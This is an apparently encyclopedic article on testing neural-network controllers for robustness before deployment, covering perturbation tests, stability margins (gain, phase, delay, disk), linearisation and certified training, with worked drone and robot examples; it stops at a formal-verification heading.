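# Robustness testing of learned controllers before deployment

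## Learned controllers and what a test before deployment must show

A learned controller is a trained function, usually a neural network, that repeatedly reads measurements from a physical or software system and sets that system's inputs while it runs. Machine-learning researchers call such a function a policy. Policies can fly small drones, steer boats or set the sending rate of a network connection. Training exposes a policy to a limited set of conditions, and real systems drift outside that set as, for example, a battery's voltage drops, a load gets heavier or a sensor ages. Robustness testing before deployment examines how the controller behaves under such changes while a failure would still do little damage.

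### A drone that holds its height

Keeping a small drone hovering two metres above the ground is a feedback control problem. In the standard vocabulary, given in a University of Illinois lecture, the plant is the system under control, here the airframe and its rotors. Sensors measure the quantity that matters (height), actuators (the motors) act on the plant, and the controller turns sensor signals into actuator signals. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a suite of simulated benchmark problems, includes a drone that moves only vertically. The drone's state is its height and vertical speed, its only input is the total thrust T, and its upward acceleration is T/m − g, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

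For a drone of one kilogram, an engineer could write the controller by hand:

T = 9.81 + 10 × (2 − h) − 4 × v

Here h is the height in metres, v the upward speed in metres per second, and T the thrust in newtons. The 9.81 balances the drone's weight, the middle term pushes the drone back towards two metres, and the last term slows it. At 1.9 metres and at rest, the rule adds one newton and the drone accelerates upwards. The rule then computes a new thrust as the height changes. A learned policy replaces this formula, with the same inputs and output but thousands of fitted numbers where the formula has three. We use the formula in place of a learned policy below because its behaviour can be worked out on paper.

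A controller and its plant form a closed loop because each action changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. In an open loop, that cycle is broken. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, feedback can hold a system to its desired behaviour even when the system's parameters change, but it can also cause instability, and it feeds sensor noise into the motion. The same text defines a stable loop as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors.

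### Where a policy comes from, and what its score means

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. For the drone, Yuan and colleagues use a reward that decreases as the squared distance from the target and the squared deviation of the thrust from its reference value increase. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train networks that map a drone's state directly to motor commands. Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations, which are states and actions recorded from a human pilot or an existing controller. Training fits the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state.

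Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the expected sum of (discounted) rewards over a given environment (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*). That environment includes fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. Making a drone heavier changes these probabilities, and the average reward under the old ones contains no information about the new ones.

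Controllers with the same average score can respond very differently to a change in load. Changing the 10 in the formula to 1 weakens the controller. In a noise-free simulator with the exact mass and a start at exactly two metres, both versions still hold the height without error and get the same perfect score. With 100 grams hung under the drone, the original settles about 10 centimetres low and the weakened version almost a metre low.

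Engineers often widen the training conditions on purpose by drawing physical parameters, delays and packet losses at random, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes. This helps, but the resulting score is an average over the chosen distribution and does not measure performance outside it. The average also hides rare disasters inside the distribution. If a controller completes 999 perfect flights and crashes once, scoring zero, its average is still 99.9% of the maximum. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) argue that ordinary random evaluation can miss catastrophic failures entirely.

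### Why errors accumulate in a closed loop

Most statistical learning theory assumes that a model's outputs don't affect the inputs it receives next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that mistakes can compound when a policy breaks this assumption, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose a task lasts T steps and a policy errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits. A single mistake can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the end of the task. This can start at any of the T steps and cause up to T mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows 10 expected mistakes per run, compared with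 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later states.

The extra cost grows more slowly with T if mistakes are easy to repair. Let ε be the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most uTε, which is linear in T as long as u does not grow with T. Accuracy on recorded data does not measure ε or u.

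Imitation errors can be worse when actions are continuous, as thrust is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems, any smooth deterministic imitator does worse in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast in these systems and the expert is smooth and predictable. The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, so an imitator that copies faithfully will destabilise one of them. Demonstrations with enough spread avoid the problem, and policies that commit to short sequences of actions at a time can also avoid it.

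These are worst cases, and a good feedback loop also absorbs errors. Random errors of one newton in the drone's thrust, many times a second, largely cancel and let it hover tolerably, but a thrust that is always half a newton short keeps it five centimetres too low for the whole flight. Accuracy on single inputs can therefore make a controller look better or worse than it is in closed loop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accordingly distinguishes the error on the expert's states from the error of the whole closed-loop trajectory, and uses stability to explain how much the two differ.

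### What a test can change

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the plant, measurements, timing or surroundings to see how the controller responds. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop: as outside forces, as a gap between the commanded and actual action, or as a gap between the true and observed state. A fuller list for the drone has six entries.

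| What changes | Example in the drone | How a tester varies it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant parameters | A payload raises the mass | Draw the mass at random, or raise it in steps |
| Sensor readings | The altimeter reads 10 cm too high | Add noise, a constant offset or a short spike |
| Delay | The thrust answers a height from 50 milliseconds ago | Hold back readings or commands, for a fixed or varying time |
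| Actuator response | A worn motor gives 90% of the commanded thrust | Scale the command, or cap its size or rate of change |
| Initial state | The flight begins with the drone already falling | Draw starting heights and speeds from a stated range |
| Surroundings | A gust presses the drone down | Apply a constant, sudden or periodic force |

Entries in the same row can differ in kind. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) multiplies each action by a factor that stays constant within a run, which imitates a worn or miscalibrated actuator. Its method does not carry over directly to saturation, where the actuator reaches its limit, or to delayed actions, because both change the control dynamics. A tester also has to decide what information the policy receives. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*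 (2026) tests a policy that takes a description of its airframe as input, and introduces errors in mass, motor response time or geometry without giving the policy any information about them.

Testers must also choose how far beyond the training conditions to test. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes a controller trained for LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. The researchers had no theoretical predictor of its robustness, so before deployment they simulated scenarios beyond the training conditions, with seismic noise at up to ten times its usual level and delays of up to 50 control steps.

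The benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) perturbs rewards as well as observations, actions and dynamics. Perturbing rewards tests the learning algorithm, because a finished policy that no longer learns does not use them.

Perturbations also interact, which is a reason to apply them together. *HypEMBER* (2026) applies measurement noise and wrong model parameters separately and then together. If height and speed both reach the hand-written rule late, the loop becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.23 seconds. Motors that deliver twice the commanded thrust leave the loop stable when there is no delay, but they cut the tolerable delay to about 0.15 seconds, which separate tests of delay and thrust would miss.

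### Three meanings of robustness

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects definitions of "robust" from the literature and finds no consensus. Much of the confusion comes from using the word for three different quantities.

Control theorists usually use "robustness" to mean the distance to instability, which is how much the loop can change before bounded disturbances can cause unbounded errors. Gain and phase margins measure this distance for changes in the strength and timing of the loop's response. For the hand-written rule, the distance measured as delay is the 0.23 seconds given above.

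Other researchers measure how far a system is from violating a requirement, because a stable drone can still be useless. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) argues that stability captures too little of what engineers want from a system. It defines a controller as robust to a set of deviations if the controller meets a requirement under all of them. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. Suppose the drone must stay within 20 centimetres of a height of two metres from the fifth second on. A payload of about 200 grams pushes its resting height to the edge of that range, even though the control loop is still stable at that weight. Falsification is the search for conditions that violate such a requirement.

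Much of the machine-learning literature instead reports how much performance a controller loses under a given perturbation. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) defines this formally. If ξ₀ is the true value of an uncertain factor such as the mass, and h is the performance, then |h(ξ) − h(ξ₀)| should be small whenever ξ is close to ξ₀. For the hand-written rule, a 100-gram change in mass worsened performance by 10 centimetres.

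The three quantities can rank the same controllers in opposite orders, so a claim that one controller is more robust must specify the quantity. The weakened rule, with 1 in place of 10, tolerates a delay of about 0.38 seconds against 0.23 for the original, so it is further from instability, but it does ten times worse under the 100-gram payload.

### From simulator to field trial

Tests also differ in how much of the loop is real. A simulator is a program that models the plant, and in a pure simulation everything around the controller is computed. Simulated tests are exactly repeatable, and a crash doesn't damage a real drone. They can also be fast. Yuan and colleagues report that a single copy of their environment runs at 10 to 20 times real time on an ordinary processor.

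An emulator runs the real controller software in real time against an imitated plant. This can mean sending real packets over an artificial link to test a network controller, or running the drone's flight program at its actual rate on imitated altimeter messages. Unlike many simulators, an emulator doesn't pause while the controller finishes its calculation, so the test shows any delay caused by slow code.

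A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control computer or the real actuators to a simulated plant. The drone's flight computer sits on a bench, receives computed heights through a cable, and sends its motor commands back to the simulation. The test therefore includes the real processor's timing and, if the real motors are connected, their response.

In a field trial, the policy controls the real plant in real surroundings, including everything that nobody thought to model. However, testers have less control over the conditions, cannot reproduce a particular gust of wind, and can do only a few runs. One remedy is to pair the trials with simulations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes this approach for a robotic boat that collects floating waste. The researchers sent the boat to a fixed set of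 goals, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and at five bearings, repeated the set under 14 conditions, and ran matched experiments in simulation and on the water. In one condition, the policy had been trained without the limit on how fast the actuators can change. Matched runs let testers measure the reality gap, which is the difference between behaviour in a simulator or emulator and in the real system.

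### Operating domain, pass criterion and claim

A verdict at any setting on this ladder also requires a stated operating domain, the range of conditions in which the controller is meant to work. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) calls robustness relative rather than absolute, and *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) includes the specified circumstances in its definition. For the drone, the domain might cover payloads up to 150 grams, delays up to 50 milliseconds, winds up to five metres per second and starting heights between one and three metres. These ranges are enough for a statement about the worst case. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each condition occurs, so Uesato and colleagues draw the starting conditions from a stated probability distribution.

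A test also needs a pass criterion, preferably one the tester fixes before seeing any results. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) discusses robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act in terms of "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". It then takes performance under standard conditions as the baseline and sets the tolerable deviation from it. Uesato and colleagues use a stricter pass-or-fail criterion, under which a run fails if the simulated car touches a wall or the simulated humanoid's head drops below a fixed height. The drone's 20-centimetre band is also a pass-or-fail criterion.

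The evidence a test needs depends on the claim its result is meant to support. "No condition in the domain breaks the requirement" needs different evidence from "fewer than one flight in a thousand breaks it". One failed flight refutes the first claim, but the second may still be true. Ten thousand flights without a failure are good evidence for the second, provided the tester drew the conditions from the stated distribution, but they cannot prove the first, because the domain contains infinitely many untested conditions. If all ten thousand flights took place in a simulator, they support a claim about the simulated drone only.

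## Stability margins and how they are computed for neural controllers

Stability margins measure how far a closed loop is from instability, like the 0.23 seconds of delay that the hand-written drone rule tolerates. For linear controllers, whose output is a fixed weighted sum of measurements and stored values, engineers can calculate margins exactly from a linear model of the plant. Neural networks are not linear. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) points out that standard training methods give no guarantees about the closed loop. The lack of guarantees has limited the use of networks in fields such as aerospace, where regulators often express robustness requirements as margins.

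### Gain, phase and delay margins

Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at the plant's input and sends in a sine wave of frequency ω, in radians per second. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and returns to the cut with a different amplitude and a lag. The ratio of the returning amplitude to the original is the loop gain at that frequency, and the lag, in degrees, gives the phase. The complex number L(jω) represents both.

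A feedback controller acts against the error, so it reverses the sign of a sine wave travelling around the loop. If the wave returns at its original size with a further lag of 180 degrees, the two reversals cancel and the oscillation can sustain itself. The loop is then at the boundary of stability, where L(jω) = −1. Here L is the open-loop transfer function and ω is the frequency of the wave.

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change, with the phase unchanged, before the loop reaches this boundary. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines it as a pair of limits, one above 1 and one below, because some loops fail when the gain falls. Engineers usually convert the factor to decibels (20 times its base-10 logarithm), so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. The phase margin is the extra lag that brings the loop to the boundary with the gain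 unchanged. The delay margin is the extra time delay that does the same. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians at a frequency of ω radians per second. If the loop gain equals 1 at a single frequency, called the crossover frequency, the delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by that frequency.

An integrator with a delay of 0.1 seconds is about the simplest plant with which to work out all three. A robot on a straight track behaves this way if its speed matches the command exactly, but a tenth of a second late. If the controller commands a speed of k times the remaining distance, then

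L(jω) = k e^(−0.1jω) / (jω)

The size of L is k/ω, and its lag is 90 degrees from the integrator plus 0.1ω radians from the delay. The total lag reaches 180 degrees at ω = 15.7, where the size is k/15.7. With k = 5, the gain can therefore grow by a factor of 3.14 before the loop becomes unstable. The size of L is 1 at ω = 5, where the delay contributes 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, leaving a phase margin of 61 degrees. Dividing this margin in radians by 5 gives a delay margin of 0.21 seconds on top of the 0.1 seconds already in the loop.

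| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | 9.9 dB (factor 3.14) | 3.9 dB (factor 1.57) |
| Phase margin | 61 degrees | 33 degrees |
| Delay margin | 0.21 s | 0.057 s |

Phase and delay margins can move in opposite directions. Doubling the drone's thrust raises the hand-written rule's phase margin from 61 to 73 degrees but shortens the delay the rule tolerates. This happens because the stronger loop has its crossover at a higher frequency, where the same delay takes up more of each cycle. The delay margin is often more useful for a controller that runs on a slow or busy computer.

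### The 6 dB and 45 degree rule

The US military specification MIL-F-9490D sets the stability margins required of flight control systems in piloted aircraft. Boeing's *Background Information and User's Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975) reprints and explains these requirements. At normal operating speeds, the specification requires at least 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin for motions between 0.06 hertz and the frequency at which the airframe first flexes noticeably. These margins apply in both directions, so the loop must remain stable when gain falls as well as when it rises. Slower motions require 4.5 dB and 30 degrees, and faster ones require 8 dB and 60 degrees. At the aircraft's limit speed, the requirement for the middle frequency range falls to 4.5 dB and 30 degrees.

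*Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) describes the current form of the rule, in the civilian standard SAE AS94900, which replaced the military one. The rule still calls for margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees at the most critical configuration and flight condition, but allows half these values when engineers examine the effect of large uncertainties in the aircraft's response. The robot's loop meets both requirements with k = 5 and neither with k = 10.

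The requirement protects against differences between the modelled aircraft and the one that flies. Boeing lists errors in the mathematical model, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, off-nominal power supplies and mistakes in calibration during maintenance. Small modifications also add up over an aircraft's years of service. For the robot with k = 5, a gain margin of 6 dB covers motors that respond twice as strongly as the model predicts. A phase margin of 45 degrees covers about 0.16 seconds of unmodelled delay at the robot's crossover frequency.

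According to Boeing, these numbers lie in the range used by earlier successful aircraft programmes and are the minimum for largely trouble-free service. The guide also describes a loop that escaped this analysis. When engineers first installed a new autopilot in one B-52 bomber, the control column began to oscillate at 4.2 hertz on the ground, and the oscillation grew until the system disconnected itself. The engineers fixed the problem by moving a force sensor and changing a filter to reduce the loop gain near that frequency. All of this experience is with conventional controllers, so it is an open question whether the same numbers are adequate for neural networks.

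Flight tests provide some evidence of how lower stability margins affect handling. Mansur and colleagues optimised two sets of gains for a conventional controller on a research helicopter. One set had to meet the usual margin rule, while the other needed only 4 dB and 35 degrees, which allowed it to reject gusts better. Two pilots flew both sets, as far as possible without knowing which was which. They found the standard set more natural and predictable, and the relaxed set nervous, with a slight tendency to over-control. The evidence is limited because the test involved only two pilots and a handful of manoeuvres.

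The same project shows how much a calculated margin depends on the plant model. The team injected test signals during flight, using an earlier set of gains, and calculated the real margins from the response. In roll, the model predicted margins of 7.3 dB and 54.6 degrees, close to the measured 7.0 dB and 53.4 degrees. In yaw, the model predicted a comfortable pass at 13.2 dB, but the measured margin narrowly failed at 5.5 dB because the model lacked one of the helicopter's modes of motion.

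### Combined changes and the disk margin

Real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once, and separate gain and phase margins do not cover simultaneous changes in both. The robot with k = 5 stays stable if its motors respond twice as strongly, or if the delay grows by 0.1 seconds, but not if both happen. Under MIL-F-9490D, engineers vary one feedback path at a time and hold the others at their nominal values, so the resulting margins also do not cover simultaneous changes in several paths.

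Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example of a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates any gain from 0.2 to 2.1 times its nominal value, which satisfies the 6 dB and 45 degree rule. Yet L(jω) passes very close to −1 between the points where the two margins are measured, so a small change in gain and phase together destabilises the loop. They note that this was rarely a problem when engineers designed simple controllers by graphical methods, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a very rich class of controllers, such as neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, can improve both separate margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes.

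The disk margin allows for both changes at once. It multiplies L by a complex number f, whose size is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase:

f = (2 + (1 − σ)δ) / (2 − (1 + σ)δ), for every complex δ with |δ| < α

With α not too large, these values of f fill a disk around the nominal value of 1. The size α sets how large the disk is, and the skew σ shifts it towards gain increases or decreases. With σ = 0, the gain can rise or fall by the same factor. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk. For a linear loop with one input and one output, it has a simple formula:

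α_max = 1 / max |S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|, where S = 1/(1 + L)

The maximum runs over all frequencies. S, the sensitivity function, becomes large wherever L comes close to −1, and this makes α_max small.

With zero skew and α = 0.667, the gain can change by any factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) = 0.5 and (2 + α)/(2 − α) = 2. If only the phase changes, the guaranteed limit φ satisfies cos φ = 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, so φ is about 37 degrees. The disk also contains combined changes, such as a gain 1.5 times too high with almost 30 degrees of extra lag. Guaranteeing both 6 dB and 45 degrees requires a disk margin of at least 0.83. The robot's loop has a disk margin of 0.88 with k = 5 and 0.37 with k = 10.

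The calculation also identifies the smallest perturbation that destabilises the loop. In another example from Seiler and colleagues, the loop L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), with s = jω, becomes unstable if the gain alone increases by a factor of 3.6 or if a lag of 29 degrees is added alone. A 23% gain increase and a 23-degree lag together are enough to destabilise it. Engineers can turn this worst combination into a small dynamic component and insert it into a detailed nonlinear simulation to test a case they might miss by varying one parameter at a time.

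A disk margin can understate how much change a loop tolerates when only one quantity varies. For the same loop, the disk guarantees stability for gain increases up to a factor of 1.59, well below the true limit of 3.6, because it also has to cover the combined changes.

### Linearising a network at an equilibrium

Close to an equilibrium, such as steady hover, a smooth neural network behaves almost like a linear controller. A small change in its output is approximately its derivatives multiplied by the small changes in its inputs. Training software can already compute these derivatives by automatic differentiation. An engineer can then replace the network with its derivatives and use the ordinary formulas for stability margins.

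Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, did this for a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. They computed optimal flights to hover from 200,000 random starting states and trained 27 networks to imitate them, using 11.8 million state-action pairs from the flights. The networks had one to nine hidden layers, each 50, 100 or 200 units wide.

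Near hover, a small deviation x from the equilibrium follows the equation

x'(t) = A x(t) + B x(t − τ)

where x' is the rate of change of x, the matrix A describes the quadcopter's own motion, B describes the feedback through the network, and τ is the delay. Solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ solves det(A + B e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0. If every λ has a negative real part, small deviations die out. Izzo and colleagues increased τ until one λ reached the imaginary axis, and the delay at that point is the delay margin.

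All 27 networks were stable at hover without delay. Their delay margins, in seconds, varied widely, as a selection shows:

| Hidden layers | 50 units wide | 100 units wide | 200 units wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.091 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.024 |

The networks with a single hidden layer tolerated delays of at least 0.134 seconds, while none of the deeper ones tolerated more than 0.091 seconds. Among the deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues found no relation between the margins and the architecture. The single-layer networks also had the highest imitation error, with a mean of about 0.03 on held-out data, against roughly 0.006 to 0.011 for the others. Low imitation error therefore did not indicate a large delay margin, and an engineer has to compute the margin for each trained network. The study reports one network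 for each architecture, so random differences between training runs may explain part of the scatter.

Linearisation needs care even in this simple setting. The networks used softplus, a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit), because the more common ReLU has a kink where the derivative does not exist. The trained networks also did not hover exactly at the target, so linearising each one first required finding its true equilibrium. More importantly, the derivatives describe the controller only at that point.

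### Raising the gain or the delay in simulation

Another approach treats the controller as a black box. In *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) trained a network to set the gains of a conventional autopilot during flight. They considered the resulting system hard to analyse with classical linear theory, so they used the physical meaning of the margins instead.

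Shin and colleagues found the gain margin by multiplying the actuator command by a factor and raising that factor until the simulated loop became unstable. They found the phase margin by inserting a delay at the same place and lengthening it until the loop began to oscillate. The phase margin in degrees is 360 × f × Δt, where f is the frequency of the oscillation in hertz and Δt is the delay in seconds. Under the same procedure, the robot with k = 5 starts to oscillate at 0.80 hertz when the extra delay reaches 0.214 seconds, which gives the 61 degrees calculated above. For the autopilot, Shin and colleagues report gain margins of more than 6 dB and phase margins of more than 45 degrees at heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres.

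This method needs no derivatives, uses only the controller's outputs, and includes every nonlinearity in the simulator, such as actuator limits. However, the result holds only for the simulated manoeuvres, because a nonlinear loop that tolerates a given gain after a small command may fail after a large one. The researchers raised the gain but did not lower it, although a loss of gain is more dangerous for an airframe that is unstable without its controller. They also varied gain and delay separately, as in the classical definitions. A tester could vary the two together over a grid, but this would take more simulations.

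### Certifying a disk margin during training

Junnarkar and colleagues prove a disk margin instead of estimating it, and they keep the proof valid throughout training. They take a linear model of the plant and add an uncertain block at its input to represent all the gain and phase changes in a disk of size α. The proof assumes only that the block's output signal is at most α times as large as its input signal, measured by the square root of the squared signal added up over time. Nonlinear and time-varying blocks can also satisfy this condition, so the certificate covers more than the classical disk margin does.

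A neural network consists of weighted sums, which are linear, and activation functions. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore likewise write the controller as a linear system connected to a separate block of activation functions. The controller may have memory, but its weighted sums contain no constant terms, so it does not shift the equilibrium. The plant and controller together then form one linear system connected to a block that contains everything uncertain or nonlinear.

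The next step replaces the contents of that block with inequalities. If v is the input of the uncertain part and w its output, then

∫ (α²v² − w²) dt ≥ 0

over any period that starts at time zero. Researchers call such a condition an integral quadratic constraint. For an activation function such as tanh, the output w always lies between zero and the input v, so w(v − w) ≥ 0 at every moment. The proof uses no other information about the activation functions.

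A computer then searches for a function V(x) = xᵀXx of the combined state x of plant and controller. V plays the role of an energy and has to be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. The search also covers non-negative weights for the constraints, and it looks for a combination in which

dV/dt + (weighted sum of the constraint expressions) ≤ 0

for all values of x and w. The constraint expressions add up over time to something that is never negative. V therefore can never rise above its starting value, whatever the uncertain block does within its limits, and the state stays bounded. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. For a fixed network, the search is a semidefinite program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues. Repeating it for different values of α gives the largest disk margin that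 the method can certify.

Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights without checking whether this proof still holds. After each training step, the program tests whether the new network still has a certificate. If it doesn't, the program moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the condition. Searching for the network and its certificate at the same time is hard because the unknowns multiply each other. A change of variables removes most of these products. Those that remain involve the weight on the uncertain block's constraint, so the program holds that weight fixed during this step. It then keeps the resulting certificate and finds the closest network that fits it.

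The researchers tested the method on a simulated cart that carries a one-metre flexible rod. The controller receives the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart with up to 20 newtons. Its reward is higher when it keeps the system near rest with little control effort. The researchers required a disk margin of 0.353 with zero skew, which guarantees a gain margin of about 3 dB and a phase margin of about 20 degrees. They trained each controller three times.

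| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks without constraints | None | About 3,000 each |
| Network with certified margin | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller with certified margin | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

With the guarantee, the network earned about a quarter less reward, but it still did much better than a linear controller with the same guarantee. The required margin is weak by aviation standards. The robot with k = 10 would just meet it, even though that robot fails both parts of the 6 dB and 45 degree rule. A stricter requirement would probably reduce the reward further, since Junnarkar and colleagues describe α as a setting that trades reward against robustness.

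The researchers trained the controller on a model of the flexible rod but calculated the margin for a simpler model with a rigid rod, as engineers often do in design. The rigid model omits the bending and the 20-newton limit. The margin protects against bending only if the bending changes the loop by no more than the disk allows at every frequency, which takes a separate calculation to check. The network was small, with 16 activation functions. Each one adds a row and a column to the matrix in the semidefinite program, so larger networks make the problem harder to solve.

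### A loop with good margins that still diverges

Margins from linearisation describe small deviations and can be badly misleading about large ones. In one simple example, the plant is x' = x + u, whose state moves away from zero without control, much as an upright pendulum falls over. The controller is a single tanh unit, u = −tanh(5x), whose output stays between −1 and 1.

Near zero, tanh(5x) is almost equal to 5x, so the controller acts like a gain of 5. The loop is then L(jω) = 5/(jω − 1). Its magnitude is 1 at ω = √24, or about 4.9, where the phase margin is about 78 degrees. The loop stays stable for any gain above a fifth of its nominal value, which allows a drop of up to 14 dB. The disk margin with zero skew is 1.33, well above the 0.83 needed for margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees.

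If the plant starts at x = 1.1, the controller pushes back with almost its full strength of 1, but the plant pushes outwards with 1.1. So x grows at a rate of about 0.1 at first, and then faster and faster. From x = 0.9, the same controller brings the plant back to zero. The boundary between these two outcomes lies just below x = 1.

Saturation has the same effect as a loss of gain. The ratio of the control to the state is 5 near zero, 1.11 at x = 0.9 and 0.91 at x = 1.1, and the state returns to zero only if the ratio is above 1. The failure at 1.1 is due to the actuator limit, since no controller with that limit could bring the state back from there. The controller's slope at zero does not depend on the limit, so neither does any margin computed from that slope.

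Flight-control engineers knew about this problem long before neural networks. MIL-F-9490D requires any analysis of the margins to include the effects of major nonlinearities. Boeing suggests repeating a linear analysis for small, medium and large movements of the control surfaces, because actuators often reach their maximum speed during large, fast movements. The same caution applies to the delay margin, including that of the adaptive controller in the section on trials, which had met its delay-margin requirement before it flew.

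A certificate based on quadratic constraints errs in the opposite direction here. The constraint for tanh requires only that its output lie between zero and its input, so it also allows an output of zero. With zero output from the controller, the plant diverges, so the search for a certificate fails. Yet the actual loop returns to zero from every start between about −1 and 1. A failed search is therefore not evidence that a loop is unstable. One remedy is to prove stability only over a stated region of states, where tighter constraints hold, as the methods in the next section do.

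### Stability as part of the controller's design

Several recent projects restrict the form of the controller so that every setting of its weights gives a stable loop. Stability then does not depend on the reward function or the training data, and training needs no separate step to restore the guarantee. *React to Surprises* (2025) sets out three requirements for nonlinear plants whose full state the controller cannot measure: the policy class should guarantee robust stability, exclude as few good policies as possible and work with standard policy-gradient training, which adjusts the weights in small steps towards higher reward.

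*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) combines a conventional controller that stabilises a drone with a neural network that adds a correction. The network's inputs are the planned flight path and the difference between the measured state and the state that a model of the drone predicted one step earlier. The network is contracting, which means that any two of its internal states converge exponentially under the same inputs.

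If the model is exact, the prediction error consists only of outside disturbances such as gusts. These disturbances do not depend on the controller's actions, so the network creates no new feedback loop. Its correction acts as one more bounded disturbance, which the conventional controller can tolerate. The proof therefore assumes a stabilising conventional controller, bounded disturbances and a correct model.

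This argument fails when the model has errors. If the drone carries an unknown payload, its acceleration differs from the prediction by an amount that depends on the thrust. The network's output then influences its own next input, and this extra loop can be unstable. Pries and Ryll state that the guarantee then requires a limit on how strongly the network reacts to its input (a Lipschitz bound). They refer to "universal stability guarantees" in their abstract, but without such a bound the guarantee applies only to the nominal model. A robustness test is meant to cover departures from that model, such as a payload or a worn motor.

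Other guarantees depend on the type of plant. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés (2025) study bilinear systems, whose only nonlinear terms are products of the state and the control input. They design controllers that make a chosen equilibrium locally exponentially stable, so that small enough deviations die out at an exponential rate. As in the saturation example, this does not by itself guarantee recovery from a large deviation.

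*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) illustrates how much a conservative proof can leave out. It studies an upright pendulum with limited torque, which resembles x' = x + u with saturation. An uncertain block changes the commanded torque by up to a fraction α at each moment. Stability for every such block implies stability for every constant gain between 1 − α and 1 + α, so the result includes a gain margin. Before the adversarial training, a program that computes guaranteed bounds for neural networks certified stability over an area of 6.0 in the plane of angle and angular speed (in radians and radians per second). That is 7.6 times the area from a baseline method that uses matrix inequalities, which suggests that the baseline missed most of the provable region. Covering the uncertain gain also made the certified area smaller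 than for another property that did not involve this uncertainty.

If a controller keeps learning after deployment, its stability margins can change with every update. The method in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) allows an update only if it satisfies a condition on the controller's gain that keeps the closed loop stable. The condition does not yet include a margin for differences between the model and the real plant, which the paper lists as future work.

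## Formal verification over a bounded set of states

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a bounded set of conditions and a requirement, and a program tries to prove that the requirement holds at every point of the set, which a finite number of simulated flights cannot do. The set can extend beyond the small deviations from equilibrium that a stability margin describes, without including every conceivable state. A certificate that must hold for every conceivable state can fail on a control loop that works well wherever it will actually operate. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts verification with falsification, which can find a violation but cannot show that there is none.

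A verification run can end in a proof, in a counterexample, or without an answer because time ran out or the calculated bounds were too loose.

### Properties of the network and properties of the loop

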